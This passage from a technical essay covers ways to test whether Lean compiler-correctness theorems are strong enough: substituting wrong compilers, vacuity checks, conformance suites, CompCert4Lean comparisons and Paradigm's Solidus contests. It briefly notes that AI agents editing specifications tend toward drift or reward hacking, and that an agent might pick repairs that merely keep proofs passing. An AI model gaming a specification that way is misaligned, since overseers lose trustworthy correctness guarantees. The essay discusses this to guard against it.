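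Some of the test programs should go wrong. In Lean, dividing an integer by 0 gives 0, because every function has to return a value. An agent that forgets to check for 0 therefore defines a language in which `print 1 / 0` prints 0. If the machine model uses the same Lean function, it agrees with the source language and the correctness proof succeeds, although an x86 processor would stop with an error. Requiring a proof that the swapped countdown prints 3 and 6 and then goes wrong exposes this mistake.

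These theorems cover only the chosen programs, and they don't involve the correctness theorem. The expected outputs should come from a language standard or an existing implementation. If the agent that wrote the semantics also supplies the outputs, it may repeat the same misunderstanding.

### A corollary for any compiler

To test the theorem itself, one can derive a concrete fact from it, such as that a certain program compiles and prints 3. The derivation is most informative if it works for any compiler that satisfies the theorem, so the statement has to take the compiler as an argument:

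```
def Correct (f : Cmd → Except String Code) : Prop :=
  ∀ S C, f S = .ok C → Safe S → Refines C S

def Total (f : Cmd → Except String Code) : Prop :=
  ∀ S, WellFormed S → ∃ C, f S = .ok C

theorem sample_works (f : Cmd → Except String Code)
    (h₁ : Correct f) (h₂ : Total f) :
  ∃ C, f sample = .ok C ∧ C ⇓ finishes [3]
       ∧ ∀ B, C ⇓ B → B = finishes [3]
```

Let `sample` be `x := 9; print x / 3`. It is well formed, so `Total f` provides a compiled program `C`. The sample is also safe, so by `Correct f` every behaviour of `C` is a behaviour of the sample. The sample's only behaviour is to print 3 and terminate. The machine semantics gives every program at least one behaviour, so `C` prints 3.

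This short proof depends on nearly every part of the statement that could be wrong. If no source program runs, nobody can prove that the sample is safe. If `Refines` is defined as `True`, or compares only whether programs terminate, it doesn't imply that the output is 3. If `WellFormed` excludes division, `Total` doesn't apply to the sample. If the machine semantics gives some programs no behaviour, the claim that `C` prints 3 can't be proved.

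Because `f` is arbitrary, the test also catches a hypothesis that assumes the hard part of the compiler's correctness. Suppose the statement takes both passes as arguments and assumes that the output of `Flatten` refines the source program. Applying the theorem to one particular `Flatten` can miss this, but nobody can prove the assumption for an arbitrary `Flatten`, because nothing is known about its output.

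The corollary covers one program, so a project needs several corollaries whose programs together use every language construct. The corollary doesn't expose a false axiom in the proof of `Correct comp`, because the axiom doesn't appear in `Correct`, so finding it still requires a list of the axioms the proof depends on. It also doesn't expose a misunderstanding of the language that both semantics share, because the corollary contains the same misunderstanding.

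### Substituting wrong compilers

Another test is to substitute a wrong compiler for `f` and try to refute `Correct f`. For the halting and looping compilers, the refutation assumes `Correct` and applies it to `print 1`, which neither compiler translates correctly. The rejecting compiler, `rejectAll`, satisfies `Correct`, so a project should instead refute `Total rejectAll`, using any well-formed program as a counterexample.

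These three compilers are so crude that a fairly weak theorem can exclude them. Compilers with a single mistake are more demanding:

| Wrong compiler | Refuting program | Source program prints | Compiled program prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| replaces every printed number with 99 | `print 1` | 1 | 99 |
| rounds quotients down | `print (0 - 7) / 2` | -3 | -4 |
| deletes every loop | the countdown | 2, 3, 6 | nothing |
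| turns constant loops into silent ones | `while 1 do print 1` | 1 forever | nothing, forever |

Suppose the approved `eval` gives no value to the division of a negative number. The refutation in the second row then fails, because `print (0 - 7) / 2` is no longer safe. An agent can also prove that the compiler that rounds down satisfies the theorem, as long as it is otherwise correct. That proof shows that the approved statement says too little, because a compiler known to be wrong satisfies it.

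If the machine model has the operands of `sub` the wrong way round, none of the refutations will reveal the error. All the wrong compilers above are still wrong in that model, so the theorem still excludes them.

In principle, each refutation also follows from a corollary like `sample_works` for the refuting program. The wrong compilers are still useful because they show which sample programs are missing. For instance, if no sample prints from inside an endless loop, the samples don't rule out the compiler in the last row.

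*Verus-SpecGym*, a test environment in which AI agents write specifications for Rust programs, uses a related method. It runs each specification on hidden examples to see whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. In one example, the agent's first specification rejected the correct output for the brackets `(())`, and the agent fixed it before submitting. Rejecting incorrect outputs corresponds to excluding wrong compilers here. No published AI compiler project seems to include refutations of wrong compilers, though they would fit easily in a challenge file as extra theorems for the agent to prove.

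### Why a failed proof attempt is weak evidence

An agent's failure to prove that the halting compiler satisfies the theorem doesn't show that the theorem is strong enough, because the agent can also fail when the proof is long or when it misses the right idea. Suppose the statement contains the two contradictory assumptions about `addr`. The halting compiler satisfies it, but an agent that doesn't notice the contradiction will attempt an ordinary proof, get stuck on `print 1`, and report that the theorem seems strong enough. An agent asked instead to prove that the halting compiler violates the theorem has to supply a map that meets both assumptions, and no such map exists.

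The port of CompCert to Lean suggests that a missing proof is only weak evidence that a statement is false. When the automatic process stopped, Wang and colleagues had 471 goals left, and nearly all were true as stated.

A refutation is a proof, so the kernel can check it, but it also needs an axiom check, like any other proof. If an agent finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the question is still open, so the statement shouldn't count as tested.

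### Vacuity detection in hardware

Hardware engineers ran into this problem decades ago. They use model checkers, programs that check whether a circuit design has a given property, such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A design that never makes a request has this property, but only vacuously.

Beer and colleagues at IBM published an efficient way to detect such cases in 1997. Their method replaces part of the property with something stronger and checks the design again. If the design still passes when "false" replaces "eventually followed by a grant", it never raises a request. The check that swaps a Lean theorem's conclusion for an opaque one follows the same principle. The IBM team reported that typically about 20 percent of properties passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design,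 the property or the assumptions about the environment.

Later work widened the definition of vacuity and found more harmless cases. Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* as looking for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. By that standard, many useful theorems are vacuous to some degree. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that, according to several studies, engineers don't consider every vacuity found in practice a problem. Similarly, a compiler theorem that covers only terminating programs may be all that its users need.

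The IBM figure is about people's first attempts at hardware properties, and nobody seems to have measured a similar rate for compiler theorems, whether people or AI systems wrote them. The test is also easier for hardware engineers, because a model checker can in principle decide whether the strengthened property holds, whereas Lean has no general procedure for deciding whether the halting compiler satisfies a theorem.

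### Conformance suites

A handful of sample programs can't cover a real language, but some languages have large official test suites. Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) describes a Lean semantics of the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) that passes 22,330 of the 22,332 official tests for one version of Ethereum's rules. According to Nethermind, the correct results for the other two are unclear.

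The tests also exposed errors in the written specification. Nethermind's developers began with the Yellow Paper, Ethereum's formal description, and found that it sometimes differed from the tests, for example in how an instruction's gas cost is calculated. They followed the tests in these cases. When the right correction wasn't evident, they consulted KEVM, another formal semantics with a long record of testing. Checking a semantics only against the Yellow Paper, however carefully, would have left these errors in place.

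A conformance suite can reveal missing and incorrect rules in the parts of the language that it exercises. It does not test `Refines` or the theorem's hypotheses, because it never involves the theorem. Many languages have no such suite. For example, Nethermind's project includes a semantics of Yul, the Solidity compiler's intermediate language. Yul had no official tests, so the developers wrote a small set themselves. They also list several features that the semantics leaves out, including the instructions that create new contracts.

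### CompCert4Lean's comparison with CompCert

A project without an official test suite can compare its work with an independent implementation. The theorem about the Lean port of CompCert relates the Lean compiler only to the Lean semantics, so Wang and colleagues also compared the port with the original. They collected 22,062 test cases from random program generators, existing test suites, handwritten programs and replays of old CompCert bugs.

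The compiled programs gave different results in 37 cases, none of which the team attributes to an error in the port. Two involve undefined behaviour. In the other 35, the program passes a structure to GCC-compiled code that reads it from a different place.

Equal output is fairly weak evidence that a translation is faithful, because a mistranslated optimisation can miss chances to improve the code and still produce correct code. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the intermediate code after each of nine stages, up to the point where the compiler assigns registers. The intermediate code was byte-for-byte identical after every stage for all 18,807 programs they could compare at O2, the setting that turns on optimisation.

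To make sure that this comparison could fail, they planted errors in the Lean compiler's passes. The comparison detected every error at the stage where they had planted it, though they planted none in the pass for tail calls. Some errors affected few programs. One that weakened constant propagation changed the code of only 27 of 180 programs, so a test on ten randomly chosen programs would have missed it about one time in five.

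The planted errors have a different purpose from the wrong compilers in the substitution test. Wang and colleagues changed only definitions, and no proof had to change. Several of the errors only make an optimisation less effective, which a correctness theorem should allow. Detecting them is evidence that the comparison is sensitive, but it isn't evidence about the theorem's strength.

A third comparison did test parts of the semantics. The team ran 202 functions that the specification uses, such as integer arithmetic and type conversions, on 37.4 million inputs, and the results matched CompCert's bit for bit. These tests matter most for floating-point arithmetic, where the port uses Lean's own model for the basic operations instead of CompCert's. The team found no theorem connecting the two models, so the tests are the only evidence that they agree.

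Wang and colleagues warn that their tests check the compiler, not the Lean semantics or statements. They never run the semantics of C or assembly as a whole, and a C rule that made too many programs undefined "would not change any test result". Campbell found this kind of gap by making CompCert's semantics executable. With an interpreter proved equivalent to the Lean semantics, one could run the same test cases on the semantics too.

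### Solidus and its public contests

Solidus is a project to build a verified compiler for Solidity in Lean. Almost everything known about it comes from Paradigm, the investment firm that runs it. Paradigm says nobody has audited the code. When it announced the project in July 2026, agents had worked on it for over 1,700 hours, at a cost of about $150,000.

The agents had built and verified the compiler's back end, which translates Yul into EVM code. The theorem is that the compiled program gives the same outputs as the Yul program on every input, leaving aside details such as gas and memory layout. The back end relies on slightly modified copies of Nethermind's semantics for Yul and the EVM. The original EVM semantics has been tested on more than 22,000 official tests, but the original Yul semantics only on a small handmade suite.

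The specification changed while the agents were proving it, because it became clear only late which statement they could prove. People decided which edits were acceptable. Paradigm warns that leaving such judgments to agents tends to lead to drift or reward hacking. At least one change made the statement stronger. The agents had spent days trying to prove that source and target programs agree under one concrete model of the outside world. The people then suggested proving agreement for every outside world in which the same call always gets the same answer, and this turned out to be easier.

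Paradigm did not build the front end, from Solidity to Yul, partly because, it says, Solidity has no formal semantics. However, *Isabelle/Solidity*, by Marmsoler, Ahmed and Brucker, presents one in a proof assistant other than Lean and tests it with a suite of unit tests. The public contest to find mistakes covers the semantics that agents wrote in Lean for Solidus.

In the contest described in Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge*, an entrant submits a Solidity contract and a call to it. The contest's software runs the call in the Lean semantics. It also compiles the contract with solc, the standard Solidity compiler, and runs the same call on a real EVM. It then compares the two runs' outcomes, returned data, recorded events and stored values. The entrant's opinion of the right answer doesn't affect the verdict. If the results differ, an agent looks for the cause and repairs the semantics.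 A later contract that would have exposed the same error then shows no difference, so each error counts only once.

The contest has two categories of error: coverage gaps, where the semantics rejects a program that solc accepts, and soundness gaps, where the semantics runs the program but gets a wrong answer. Coverage gaps are the greater danger for a future theorem about the front end, because a theorem that exempted rejected programs would silently leave them out. A soundness gap would more often obstruct the proof, unless the front end had the same mistake.

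Two typical entries revealed gaps in cases that few people would think to test while reading a definition. danrobinson's *Submission 9bcf645a* (2026) revealed a coverage gap in which the semantics looked up the types of a structure's fields in the current contract instead of where the structure is declared. danrobinson's *d204 push-after-dangling-write deep-clears (WS2 residue)* (2026) revealed a soundness gap. When a program extended an array, the semantics erased the contents of the new element, whereas the real compiler's code only increases the length.

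By 23 October 2026, the ten most successful entrants in Paradigm's *Break the Formal Semantics* had 252 confirmed findings between them, from 944 attempts. That is a large number of distinct errors in a semantics meant to define correctness. The count doesn't show how many errors remain, because entrants look for unusual programs and the leaderboard doesn't show whether new findings are becoming rarer. The share of ordinary published contracts on which the two sides disagree would be a better measure.

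Repairs can also affect existing proofs. rappie_eth's *Dynamic-array copy from a fixed mapping-bearing struct element panics* (2026) has the status "needs review", meaning the agent either could not confidently classify the finding or broke a proof it could not fix. Sending such cases to a person is sensible, because the agent might otherwise choose whichever repair keeps the proofs intact.

In a separate contest, entrants try to make the back end's output run more efficiently. Paradigm's *How it works* lists the frozen files, which include the theorem and the semantics, and permits only Lean's three standard axioms. Entrants may rewrite everything else. Under the rules, any rewrite that passes these checks is called "correct by construction", but it is correct only in the sense defined by the frozen statement. In its announcement, Paradigm is more cautious and expects that some submissions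 will be able to exploit gaps in the verification.

The compiler's theorem is strong enough to rule out stack overflow in compiled code, so the compiler rejects functions whose recursion depth depends on the input. CakeML accepts such programs, but its theorem exempts runs that exhaust the stack.

According to Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026), entrants set 13 records between 25 and 30 July and reduced the total gas for a private set of contracts by 33 percent. The largest single improvement was 18.76 percent. Exploiting a gap that let a compiler discard whole programs would probably have saved much more gas, so the record holders apparently found no such gap or didn't use one. A gap that affected only rare programs would hardly change the total.
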